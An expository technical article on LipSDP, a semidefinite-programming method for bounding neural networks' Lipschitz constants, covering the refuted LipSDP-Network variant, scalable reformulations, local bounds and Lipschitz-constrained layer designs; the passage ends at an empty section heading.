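# LipSDP: how Mahyar Fazlyab's Lipschitz bounds for neural networks were corrected, extended and criticised

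## What LipSDP computes, and the variant that was disproved

LipSDP bounds how much a neural network's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania introduced it in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Such bounds matter because small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can flip the decision of an otherwise accurate classifier, and because the stability of a machine controlled by a network depends on how sharply the network responds to small errors. LipSDP computes the bound by solving a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can solve to its global optimum. The 2019 paper offered three variants, and the one it described as the most accurate turned out to be wrong.

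The networks are feed-forward. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed function, the activation, to every entry of the result. Two common activations are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each entry together with its activation is a neuron. The output layer also applies a weight matrix and a bias, but no activation.

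### The Lipschitz constant and the norm product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest number L such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. A Lipschitz bound is a number that is provably at least L, and it is tight if it is close to L.

A classifier produces one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. If the input moves by at most ε, the vector of scores moves by at most Lε. The prediction can change only if the vector reaches a point where the top two scores are equal. The shortest way there is to lower the top score by half the gap and raise the second by half, which moves the vector by the gap divided by √2. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore prove that the prediction cannot change within radius ε as long as L·ε·√2 is at most the gap. With a gap of 3 and L = 10, the certified radius is about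 0.21. If the best available bound is 20 instead of 10, the radius halves. An overestimate of L makes the certified radius smaller than it could be, whereas an underestimate can certify predictions that an attacker can change.

Computing L exactly is NP-hard in general, as *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) points out. Nobody therefore expects an exact algorithm that stays fast as networks grow. The norm product bound is faster to compute and multiplies the largest singular values of all the weight matrices. It is a valid Lipschitz bound because a matrix's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and ReLU and tanh never increase the distance between two inputs.

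This bound is usually loose, and a network small enough to check by hand shows why. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, built it with one input, two tanh neurons and one output. The input weights are W0 = (−1, −1), the hidden biases are −1 and 1, the output weights are W1 = (−1, 1), and the output bias is −0.5. Written out, the network is

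f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Between −π/2 and π/2, the network approximates the cosine with an error of at most 0.0843. Its slope at any point is d1 − d2, where d1 and d2 are the slopes of tanh at the two neurons' inputs. The network is steepest near x = ±1.06, where the absolute value of its slope is about 0.93, so L ≈ 0.93.

Both weight matrices have largest singular value √2, so the norm product is 2. This product allows for the worst case, in which the direction W0 stretches most is mapped onto the direction W1 stretches most. Here W0 sends every input along the direction (1, 1), which W1 maps to zero, so without the activations the output would not depend on the input at all. The product also uses only one fact about tanh, that it never enlarges a difference, and a function with slope −1 would satisfy that too. The difference d1 − d2 can reach 2 only if one of the slopes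 is −1. LipSDP uses the fact that the slopes of tanh lie between 0 and 1.

### From slope limits to a semidefinite program

An activation is slope-restricted on [α, β] if the straight line joining any two points on its graph has a slope between α and β. For ReLU and tanh, α = 0 and β = 1. If two inputs to a network with one hidden layer differ by Δx, the inputs to its neurons differ by some Δv and the neurons' outputs by some Δz. The biases cancel, so Δv = W0Δx and the network's output changes by W1Δz.

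For neuron i, the ratio of Δzi to Δvi is the slope of a chord, hence between 0 and 1. That gives one quadratic inequality per neuron:

Δzi(Δvi − Δzi) ≥ 0.

(For general limits it reads (Δzi − αΔvi)(βΔvi − Δzi) ≥ 0.) Multiply the inequality for neuron i by 2λi, where λi is any non-negative number, and add them all up. With the λi on the diagonal of a matrix T, the multiplier matrix, the sum is

2Δzᵀ T(W0Δx − Δz) ≥ 0.

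The goal is to show that ‖W1Δz‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for some number ρ as small as possible. LipSDP looks for a ρ and a T that satisfy

‖W1Δz‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2Δzᵀ T(W0Δx − Δz) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δz whatsoever, including combinations the network can never produce. For the combinations it can produce, the last term is non-negative. The first two terms must then add up to zero or less, so √ρ is a Lipschitz bound.

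Requiring the inequality for all vectors loses some accuracy but makes the condition easy to check. The left-hand side is a quadratic form, which is never positive exactly when its matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The matrix, M(ρ, T), has −ρI in its upper left block, W0ᵀT and its transpose off the diagonal, and −2T + W1ᵀW1 in the lower right. Because M depends linearly on ρ and T, minimising ρ under this condition is a semidefinite program. The reported bound is L = √ρ.

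The same method works in principle for deeper networks. Every neuron in every layer contributes its inequality, with the previous layer's output changes in place of Δx. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) writes the result as one large matrix in which each layer's weights link only neighbouring blocks, and ranks the LipSDP bound as the least conservative one with a polynomial-time guarantee. Fazlyab and colleagues use slope limits of 0 and 1 for the sigmoid activation as well, but Pauli and colleagues note that its steepest slope is 1/4. With one hidden layer, replacing 1 with 1/4 makes the bound four times smaller.

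The three variants differ in how many unknowns T contains:

- LipSDP-Neuron has one λ per neuron, so T is any diagonal matrix with non-negative entries.
- LipSDP-Layer has one λ per layer, which all neurons in the layer share. It is faster and less accurate.
- LipSDP-Network adds one further unknown for every pair of neurons, so that T is no longer diagonal. The number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons, and Fazlyab and colleagues found this variant intractable for even modestly large networks.

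On the page that accompanies their code, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) run all three variants on a random network with hidden layers of 10, 30 and 20 neurons. LipSDP-Layer gives a bound of 39.839. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Network both give 36.482, so the 1,770 extra unknowns in LipSDP-Network make no difference to three decimal places.

### The valid bound on the example network

For the two-neuron network, setting T = I, the identity matrix, gives W0ᵀT = (−1, −1) and makes all four entries of −2T + W1ᵀW1 equal to −1. With ρ = 1, every entry of M is −1. Its eigenvalues are −3, 0 and 0, so the condition holds and the Lipschitz bound is 1, half the norm product. LipSDP-Layer gives the same bound because T = I has a single shared λ.

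No other diagonal T gives a smaller bound. Substituting Δx = 1 and Δz = (−1, 0) into the quadratic form cancels the terms with λ1 and leaves 1 − ρ. This must be at most zero, so ρ is at least 1. These values of Δx and Δz correspond to the first neuron responding with slope 1 and the second not responding at all. Biases of −1 and 1 rule this out, because the two neurons are too close together on the tanh curve. But the biases cancelled at the start of the derivation and do not appear in M, so the bound must hold for every choice of biases. With biases of −3 and 3, the true constant is already at least 0.9999.

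*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) calls this target the formal global Lipschitz constant. It is the largest slope a network could have if every activation could take any slope within its limits, independently of the others. For the example, it is the maximum of d1 − d2 with both slopes between 0 and 1, which is 1. LipSDP gives exactly this value here, and the whole difference between 1 and 0.93 comes from ignoring the biases.

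LipSDP can overestimate the formal constant, but for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, the LipSDP-Neuron bound is at most √(π/2), about 1.25, times that constant. This follows from work by Wang and colleagues, who approximated the formal constant with a relaxation related to the one used for the Max-Cut problem on graphs, and showed that LipSDP-Neuron is the dual of the same program. They also cite a hardness result for the underlying matrix problem which suggests that no efficient method can guarantee a better factor. The guarantee does not extend to the true constant, which can be much smaller than the formal one when the biases matter.

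### The counterexample

LipSDP-Network rests on an attractive idea. All neurons use the same activation, so a chord can also join the point of one neuron to the point of another, and its slope has to obey the same limits. Fazlyab and colleagues turned this into an extra inequality for each pair of neurons i and j:

2(Δzi − Δzj)((Δvi − Δvj) − (Δzi − Δzj)) ≥ 0.

In the multiplier matrix, such a pair contributes a non-negative multiple of (ei − ej)(ei − ej)ᵀ, where ei is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. According to Lemma 1 of the 2019 paper, the weighted sum remains non-negative for all such T.

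Pauli and colleagues refuted this with the example network. They took T = (e1 − e2)(e1 − e2)ᵀ, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Because both input weights equal −1, TW0 is zero. W1ᵀW1 equals T, so the lower right block of M is −2T + T = −T. M therefore has −ρ in the upper left corner, −T in the lower right block and zeros elsewhere, so it has no positive eigenvalue for any ρ above 0. As a result, LipSDP-Network gives Lipschitz bounds arbitrarily close to zero for a network that approximates a cosine. These bounds are invalid, because moving the input from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1.02 to 0.46, which rules out every L below 0.55.

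Both neurons receive the same change in input, so Δv1 − Δv2 = 0 and the pair inequality reduces to −2(Δz1 − Δz2)² ≥ 0, which holds only if their outputs also change by the same amount. But when x goes from 0 to 1, the first neuron's output moves from tanh(−1) to tanh(−2), a change of −0.20, and the second's moves from tanh(1) to tanh(0), a change of −0.76. The changes differ because the tanh curve is steeper between 0 and 1 than between −2 and −1.

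The gap in the proof is in the step from neuron values to differences between values. Fazlyab and colleagues first prove, correctly, that if one function φ with φ(0) = 0 produces all the outputs, then chords between neurons obey the slope limits. They then apply this lemma to changes in input and output. For a neuron that starts at the point a, the map from input change δ to output change is φ(a + δ) − φ(a), which is slope-restricted and vanishes at zero. But the starting point a differs from neuron to neuron, and so does this shifted function, whereas comparing two neurons requires a function common to both. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, give the same diagnosis and add that the richer multipliers came from earlier work on the stability of systems with repeated nonlinearities.

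Pauli and colleagues also test Lemma 1 directly, without a network, using two ReLU neurons and the input pairs (0, 1) and (−1.5, 0). The inputs differ by (1.5, 1) and the outputs by (0, 1). With the same T as before, the quadratic form is 2·(0.5)·(−1) − 2·(−1)² = −3. The paper prints −2, which is the value for an input of −1 instead of −1.5. Both values are negative, so either one contradicts the lemma.

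Pair constraints hold whenever both neurons are evaluated at the same input, because a single function then produces both values. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) use them this way in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*. They fix one target input, whose output is known, and bound how far the output can move from that known value when the input moves within a small ball. Their constraints describe the neurons' values at the moved input, so they don't need to extend the constraints from values to differences.

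### What survived, and how the correction travelled

The 2019 argument still holds for diagonal T, because that case needs no comparison between neurons. Pauli and colleagues restated the theorem with diagonal T in the paper that contains the counterexample. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) proves the inequality in one line. The chord slopes form a diagonal matrix J with entries between 0 and 1, so the weighted sum becomes 2Δvᵀ J T(I − J)Δv, which cannot be negative. The duality result of Wang and colleagues separately confirms LipSDP-Neuron for one hidden layer.

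LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer are therefore sound. The main comparison in the 2019 paper is also sound, since Fazlyab and colleagues compared these two variants with earlier methods, using networks with five hidden layers trained to recognise handwritten digits. They also remarked that the tightest relaxation gives values almost equal to a simple lower bound. That is now much weaker evidence of accuracy, because values that need not be upper bounds can be close to a lower bound and still be inaccurate.

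Specialists soon noted the correction. Revay and colleagues wrote in October 2020 that the original claim "is not true" and cited the counterexample. Wang and colleagues reported the flaw in 2022 and used the name LipSDP only for the Neuron variant. In 2024 Pauli and colleagues stated in a footnote that Lemma 1 is incorrect and that T must be diagonal.

The preprint of the 2019 paper still contains the original, false Lemma 1, and on their code page Fazlyab and colleagues still recommend LipSDP-Network as the most accurate variant, with no warning. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a recent survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), correctly gives the diagonal set but credits it to Lemma 1, and its account of LipSDP does not mention the correction. Anyone who follows the citation will find a larger set that does not work. Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity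 in neural networks* (2025), refers to the set of admissible T without defining it, so its readers must also go to the 2019 paper for the definition. The error is most dangerous for people who run the code, because LipSDP-Network returns a smaller number, which looks like an improvement.

### Activations without slope limits

The valid form of LipSDP still requires slope-restricted activations, and some popular activations are not slope-restricted. GroupSort divides the neurons of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group; MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. Both are used in networks designed to have small Lipschitz constants because they preserve the length of gradients. But each output depends on several inputs, so a limit on the slope of a single neuron does not describe them. Pauli and colleagues rewrote MaxMin as a small ReLU network with a skip connection and applied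 LipSDP to that. They obtained ρ = 2, which gives a bound of √2 for a function whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

Their remedy is a new set of quadratic constraints, which use the fact that sorting never increases the distance between two vectors and leaves the sum of each group unchanged. A third activation, Householder, which reflects a group of values when they fall on one side of a plane, gets similar constraints. For MaxMin with one hidden layer, each group has a multiplier block T = λI + γE, where E is the matrix of ones, λ is non-negative and γ may have either sign. The bound √ρ is valid if neither ρI − W0ᵀTW0 nor T − W1ᵀW1 has a negative eigenvalue. This condition has as many unknowns as LipSDP-Neuron.

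If MaxMin replaces the two tanh neurons in the example network, setting λ = 2 and γ = −1 gives the T with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is the same matrix for which LipSDP-Network failed, and the condition again holds for every ρ above 0. Here the answer is correct, because the inputs to the two neurons always differ by exactly 2 and the output depends only on the difference between the sorted values, so the network is constant.

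## Making the semidefinite program solvable for larger networks

LipSDP-Neuron gives valid bounds, but its matrix M(ρ, T) has a row and a column for every input and every hidden neuron. The matrix has three rows for the example network and 1,784 for a network that takes 28 × 28 pixel images as input and has 1,000 hidden neurons. The solver must find values of ρ and T for which the matrix has no positive eigenvalue.

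For networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took Fazlyab and colleagues 5.22 seconds with 500 neurons and 734.63 seconds with 3,000, about 140 times as long for six times as many neurons. They also bounded a network with 500 layers and 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds. That product is a valid bound but usually a loose one, for the same reasons as the norm product.

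Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, say that the computation LipSDP needs grows exponentially with the number of layers. Their own timings look closer to cubic growth. On random networks with 60 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 28 seconds at 10 layers and 211 at 20. LipSDP-Layer uses one unknown per layer instead of 60, but it still took 102 seconds at 20 layers because the matrix stays the same size.

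Memory can limit LipSDP before running time does. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a standard solver on a LipSDP matrix with 4,021 rows, and it ran out of memory on a server with 528 GB. They concluded that LipSDP cannot scale to modern architectures, which have at least thousands of neurons.

### Splitting the matrix between layers

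Most entries of the matrix are zero, because a layer's weights link it only to the layer before. The nonzero entries form square blocks along the diagonal, each covering two consecutive layers and overlapping its neighbour in the layer they share. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) used this pattern to break up the constraint. By a theorem about such patterns, which mathematicians call chordal, the large matrix has no positive eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of blocks that have none either. Three of LipSDP's authors (Robey, Hassani and Pappas) worked on the paper, but Fazlyab did not.

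An example is a chain with one input, two hidden layers of one neuron each, one output and all weights equal to 1. Its LipSDP matrix has the rows (−ρ, λ1, 0), (λ1, −2λ1, λ2) and (0, λ2, 1 − 2λ2). When ρ and both λ are 1, the middle entry is −2. The two blocks share this entry, and splitting it equally gives each block the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each block has eigenvalues 0 and −2, so both are negative semidefinite, which proves a Lipschitz bound of 1. In a larger network, the solver searches for T and the split of the shared entries at the same time. A suitable split exists whenever the full constraint holds, so this method, Chordal-LipSDP, returns the same bound as LipSDP.

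The largest network that Xue and colleagues tested had two inputs and 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons. Chordal-LipSDP splits this network's single matrix of 2,452 rows into 49 blocks, one with 52 rows and the rest with 100. They ran LipSDP and Chordal-LipSDP on 50 random networks, with widths from 10 to 50 and depths from 5 to 50. Chordal-LipSDP was clearly faster above a depth of 20. At a depth of 10 or less it was not reliably faster, probably because handling the many small constraints and the large equation that links them takes more time than it saves. It also needs more memory than LipSDP. On the largest network, a machine with 125 GB of memory killed the process under some settings.

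Those settings involve a parameter τ, which adds a pair term to T for any two neurons at most τ places apart in the numbering. With τ = 0 the method is LipSDP-Neuron. Xue and colleagues found that raising τ quickly lowered the estimate by at least a factor of ten, and presented this as extra accuracy for little extra computation. But the added terms are the pair constraints that the counterexample refutes, and τ = 1 is enough to allow the multiplier matrix used in the counterexample. In a footnote added after publication, Xue and colleagues acknowledge the counterexample and say that in general only τ = 0 certifies the Lipschitz constant. The decomposition is still correct, as are the speed comparisons at τ = 0.

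Chordal-LipSDP helps only with network depth. Each block is as large as two adjacent layers combined, so a network with one hidden layer, such as the 3,000-neuron network from 2019, has a single block and would not benefit.

### Replacing the constraint with an eigenvalue penalty

Standard solvers for semidefinite programs use interior-point methods, whose memory needs grow steeply with the matrix. First-order methods, the kind that trains neural networks, need only gradients and run well on graphics processors (GPUs). They do not handle an eigenvalue constraint directly, so Wang and colleagues moved the constraint into the objective. For a network with a single output, their version, EP-LipSDP, minimises

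ζ + p · max(0, λmax(C)),

where C is a slightly enlarged form of the LipSDP matrix, λmax(C) is its largest eigenvalue, and ζ/2 is the Lipschitz bound when C has no positive eigenvalue.

The difficulty is choosing a large enough penalty p. If p is too small, the minimum violates the constraint and the bound is invalid. Wang and colleagues found a sufficient value by adding redundant inequalities that limit the change in each neuron's output to the norm of its weights times the change in the input. For one hidden layer, p is then 2 plus the sum of the squared norms of the neurons' weight vectors.

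To see that this suffices, suppose the largest eigenvalue of C is α > 0. Adding pα to ζ, and α to the unknown attached to the input and to every unknown attached to a redundant inequality, subtracts α from every eigenvalue of C, so the constraint now holds. The objective stays the same because the increase in ζ equals the penalty removed. The two problems therefore have the same minimum. The argument also applies to any intermediate point, so a user can stop the computation early and still have a valid bound, provided the last eigenvalue is exact. For the example network, p is 4, the minimum of ζ is 2, and the Lipschitz bound is again 1.

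The bound depends heavily on where the optimisation starts. Wang and colleagues derived a starting point that gives the norm product bound, which the optimisation then improves. Their implementation, LipDiff, lowered the bound for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 35.45 to 14.82 in 46 minutes. From a random start, the bound fell only to 1,732.

That network has the largest matrix they handled in one piece, with 22,529 rows. On a small network for handwritten digits, where LipSDP also runs, LipDiff gave a bound of 4.90 and LipSDP 4.82. Wang and colleagues describe LipDiff's memory use as roughly linear in the size of the constraint, which is true only if size means the number of entries. When the number of rows grew by a factor of about 22, from 1,041 to 22,529, memory use grew by a factor of about 500, from 118 MB to 60 GB. That is already three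 quarters of the memory on the GPU they used.

Their paper's title mentions ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and they obtained a bound for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, that is 73% below the norm product. They could not apply the method to AlexNet as a whole, so they cut it into sub-networks and multiplied the bounds, as Fazlyab and colleagues had done in 2019. EP-LipSDP answers much of the objection about memory, and unlike Chordal-LipSDP it does not depend on the network being deep.

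### Choosing the multipliers one layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani introduced a different approach, ECLipsE, in 2024. It eliminates layers from the LipSDP matrix one at a time, much like solving a system of equations by substitution. After each step, a matrix P with one row per neuron in the current layer summarises everything before it. The full constraint holds exactly when every matrix in this sequence satisfies its own condition, so computation grows only linearly with depth.

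The elimination is exact, but ECLipsE loses accuracy because it fixes each layer's multipliers before it reaches the later layers. At each layer it solves a small semidefinite program that involves only that layer's weights, the next layer's weights and P. With one hidden layer, this program includes all the network's weights, so ECLipsE coincides with LipSDP-Neuron and gives a bound of 1 on the example network.

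ECLipsE-Fast drops the small programs as well and uses a formula, which *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* restates. Start with P0 = I. For each hidden layer with weights Wk, let σ be the largest eigenvalue of WkPk⁻¹Wkᵀ, give all neurons in the layer the multiplier 1/σ, and compute

Pk+1 = (2/σ)I − (1/σ²)WkPk⁻¹Wkᵀ.

The bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WP⁻¹Wᵀ, where W is the output weight matrix and P is the last matrix in the sequence.

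On the example network, W0W0ᵀ is the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, which makes σ = 2 and gives P1 the rows (3/4, −1/4) and (−1/4, 3/4). The output weights (−1, 1) are an eigenvector of P1 with eigenvalue 1, so W1P1⁻¹W1ᵀ = 2. ECLipsE-Fast therefore gives a bound of √2 ≈ 1.41, between the norm product of 2 and the LipSDP bound of 1.

Usman Syed and Bin Hu, who wrote the 2025 paper, trace the difference to the choice of multiplier. Any multiplier c/σ with c between 0 and 2 gives a valid bound, and ECLipsE-Fast uses c = 1. That choice makes the smallest eigenvalue of the next P as large as possible, which is sensible if nothing is known about the weights that follow. In the example, though, the smallest eigenvalue has eigenvector (1, 1), which the output weights map to zero. The bound there is √(2/c), so it falls towards 1 as c approaches 2.

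Syed and Hu derive three further formulas. Two replace the eigenvalue σ with sums of absolute values along the rows of WkPk⁻¹Wkᵀ, which are quicker to compute, and the third treats the diagonal of that matrix separately. No formula is best for every network, so they suggest computing all of them for several values of c and keeping the smallest result. On networks trained on handwritten digits, this lowered the ECLipsE-Fast bound by 3 to 8%, for instance from 18.79 to 17.32. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the bound fell from 74.57 to 67.64. Setting c = 1.3, which helped on the digit networks, made the bound worse on the random ones.

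### The methods on the same networks

Xu and Sivaranjani ran most of these methods on random networks with five inputs and two outputs. They ran LipDiff on a GPU with 80 GB of memory and the others on a laptop with 16 GB. The table gives their results for the deepest and widest network in each of their two series. For the larger of these two networks, both LipSDP variants had to be run on ten-layer pieces, with three pieces running in parallel.

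| Method | Bound, 25 layers of 60 | Time | Bound, 70 layers of 120 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 106,596 | – | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 7.9 | 417 s | 32,328 (in pieces) | 1,604 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 30.6 | 186 s | 678,056 (in pieces) | 412 s |
| LipDiff | 94,251 | 145 s | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 9,192 s |
| ECLipsE | 34.2 | 44 s | 67,676 | 771 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 270 | 0.05 s | 3.1 × 10⁷ | 0.56 s |

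Choosing multipliers layer by layer loosens the bound more as networks get deeper. At 60 neurons per layer, the ECLipsE bound is 1.2 times the LipSDP-Neuron bound at 5 layers and 4.3 times at 25. For ECLipsE-Fast, the ratio rises from 2 to 34. Syed and Hu tested other networks and did not compare their bounds with LipSDP, but an improvement of 10% or less would close very little of a gap as large as those at 25 layers.

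Cutting the network into pieces also loosens the bound. In the same experiments, GLipSDP, a reformulation of LipSDP by Pauli and colleagues, matched the uncut LipSDP-Neuron bound on all 20 of the smaller networks, so it can replace that bound in comparisons where LipSDP is too slow. With 60 neurons per layer, the bound computed from pieces was 2.2 times the GLipSDP bound at 30 layers and 8.8 times at 70. The 500-layer network of 2019 was cut into a hundred pieces, so its bound may have been looser by a far larger factor.

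Even so, LipSDP-Neuron applied in pieces gave a smaller bound than ECLipsE on all 20 larger networks, usually by a factor of two to three. ECLipsE was usually faster on these networks and needed only one processor core. It still slows down as networks get wider. At 70 layers, going from 60 to 120 neurons per layer multiplied its running time by almost five. ECLipsE-Fast avoids the slowdowns from both depth and width, but its bounds are less accurate.

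LipDiff does badly in this comparison. On the smaller network it improves on the norm product by 12%, while LipSDP-Neuron does so by a factor of 13,000. On every network with 50 or more layers, LipDiff's bound is above the norm product. (Xu and Sivaranjani write that this happened on all their larger networks, but their table shows LipDiff slightly below the norm product at 30 layers.) The penalty p is a likely cause. For deep networks it contains products of the squared norms of many weight matrices, so a tiny leftover eigenvalue adds an enormous amount to the bound. LipDiff starts at the norm product, so an implementation that kept the best bound found so far would never end above it. The results of Wang and colleagues come from networks with few layers and are probably a poor guide to very deep ones.

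This comparison covers only fully connected networks and does not include Chordal-LipSDP. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work.

### Bounds for a limited region of inputs

Every bound so far holds for all pairs of inputs, but certifying a prediction only requires knowing how the network behaves near one input. In 2025, Xu and Sivaranjani extended ECLipsE to this case with an algorithm called ECLipsE-Gen-Local. The user specifies a ball of inputs by its centre and radius. The algorithm computes the value that each neuron receives at the centre and uses the matrix P to bound how far that value can move within the ball. This gives an interval of possible inputs for each neuron, and on that interval the slope of tanh usually varies much less than its full range of 0 to 1. The algorithm then uses these narrower slope limits to choose the layer's multipliers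 and moves on to the next layer.

This makes the biases matter again, because they determine where on the tanh curve each neuron operates. In the example network with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the first neuron receives values from −1.5 to −0.5 and the second from 0.5 to 1.5, so both slopes lie between 0.181 and 0.786. With T = I, the LipSDP condition for general slope limits gives a bound equal to the difference between these two limits, 0.606. This is the exact Lipschitz constant on the interval, because the network's slope reaches that size at both ends. On the wider interval from −2 to 2, the bound is 0.99, only slightly below the global bound of 1, while the true value is 0.93.

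The most accurate variant of the algorithm behaves similarly on a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, where the norm product is 3 × 10¹⁰. Its bound is about 85,000 within a radius of 1/5, drops to 0.009 at 1/25, and reaches 0.0015 at 1/3125, which is the norm of the derivative at the centre. No valid bound can be smaller than this norm, so the method is essentially exact for very small balls. The experiment does not show how close the bound of 85,000 is to the true Lipschitz constant within the radius of 1/5.

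Xu and Sivaranjani also report local bounds more than 10⁹ times smaller than those of LipSDP-Neuron applied in pieces. These ratios are so large mostly because the network is almost flat in the chosen ball, while the LipSDP bound covers all inputs. The local bound is sometimes larger than the global bound, although a local Lipschitz constant can never exceed the global one. For the network with 60 layers of 60 neurons, the local bound was 55, while LipSDP-Neuron applied in pieces gave a global bound of 25. Both bounds hold within the ball, so the smaller one is the better choice there.

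A more practical test used a classifier for handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to have small derivatives. Its norm product was 236. For a sample of 20 test images, the local bounds gave certified radii on average 6.14 times those from the norm product. Xu and Sivaranjani did not compute a global LipSDP bound for this classifier, although its LipSDP matrix would have only 1,168 rows, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from restricting the inputs.

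## Network layers built to satisfy the LipSDP condition

All the methods so far compute a Lipschitz bound for a trained network but don't reduce it. Other researchers have used the LipSDP condition at the design stage, restricting the weights so that a chosen Lipschitz bound holds whatever values training gives the parameters. Because the bound is already known, certifying a prediction takes only one run of the network, to find the gap between the two highest scores. In *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) processed the validation images of Tiny-ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes, in 8 seconds. A rival method that computes a local Lipschitz bound for each image took 41 minutes.

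### Solving the program during training

Early versions of this idea kept the solver. The LipSDP matrix contains products of the multipliers and the weights, so it is not linear when both are unknown. Pauli and colleagues, in the paper with the counterexample, therefore held T fixed and moved the term W1ᵀW1 into a block row of its own. For one hidden layer the matrix then has the block rows

(−L²I, W0ᵀT, 0), (TW0, −2T, W1ᵀ), (0, W1, −I),

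which are linear in the weights. Training alternates between two copies of the weights. Gradient descent lowers the classification error of the first copy, a semidefinite program finds values for the second that satisfy the condition, and a penalty pulls the two copies together. In the version that enforces a fixed bound, the second copy satisfies it after every round. A sensible T comes from running LipSDP on a network trained in the ordinary way.

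On handwritten digits, with 50 hidden neurons, penalising the Lipschitz bound during training lowered it from 96.6 to 8.74, while accuracy fell from 96.65% to 96.45%. A standard penalty on large weights reached a similar bound, 9.49, but accuracy dropped to 90.58%. Training with the bound penalty took 2,566 seconds instead of 56. According to *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, this approach and a related one with barrier functions become impractical at around 1,000 neurons.

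### A condition for one layer

Araujo and colleagues removed the solver by writing down solutions of the semidefinite program in advance. Their SDP-based Lipschitz layer, SLL for short, is

h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b),

where σ is ReLU, tanh or sigmoid and T is diagonal. The layer is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never enlarges the distance between two inputs, whenever T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue. (This T is not LipSDP's multiplier matrix. Here 2T⁻¹ plays that role.)

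The proof is short. With Δx, Δv = WᵀΔx and Δz defined as for LipSDP, expanding the square gives

‖Δh‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 4Δzᵀ T⁻¹Δv + 4Δzᵀ T⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹Δz.

The condition on T allows T to replace WᵀW in the last term, which can only make that term larger. Hence

‖Δh‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − 4Δzᵀ T⁻¹(Δv − Δz).

The term after the minus sign is a weighted sum of LipSDP's slope inequalities, one per neuron, so it cannot be negative. The proof cites Lemma 1 of the 2019 paper only for diagonal matrices, for which the lemma is true.

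The same condition also makes the linear layer WT^(−1/2)x + b 1-Lipschitz. Several layers that other researchers had derived in quite different ways turn out to be particular choices of T:

| Layer | Diagonal entries of T | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | all equal to ‖W‖² | linear |
| Orthogonal layers | all equal to 1, with WᵀW = I | linear |
| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | Tii = Σj \|WᵀW\|ij | linear |
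| Convex potential layer (CPL) | all equal to ‖W‖² | residual |
| SLL | Tii = Σj \|WᵀW\|ij · qj/qi | residual |

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, and "residual" means that h(x) adds a correction to its input. CPL is thus the residual counterpart of spectral normalisation. The residual form matters in practice because gradients pass through many such layers without vanishing.

AOL's formula relies on Gershgorin's theorem, which implies that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. AOL uses the smallest T for which T − WᵀW passes this test. Araujo and colleagues proved that this choice brings the rescaled weights closer to an orthogonal matrix than any other T that passes, which explains the layer's name. SLL adds one positive number qᵢ per neuron. These numbers rescale the rows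 and columns before the test without changing the eigenvalues, and training adjusts them along with the weights.

Take W with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then WᵀW has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its largest eigenvalue is 2.62, so spectral normalisation and CPL use T = diag(2.62, 2.62). AOL uses T = diag(2, 3). With r = q2/q1, SLL uses

T = diag(1 + r, 2 + 1/r).

T − WᵀW then has the rows (r, −1) and (−1, 1/r). Its determinant is zero for every r, so neither diagonal entry of T could be smaller without raising the other. Setting r = 1 gives AOL's choice and r ≈ 1.62 gives CPL's. Since a larger Tii weakens neuron i, training can adjust the neurons' relative influence through the q.

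### The correction of October 2023

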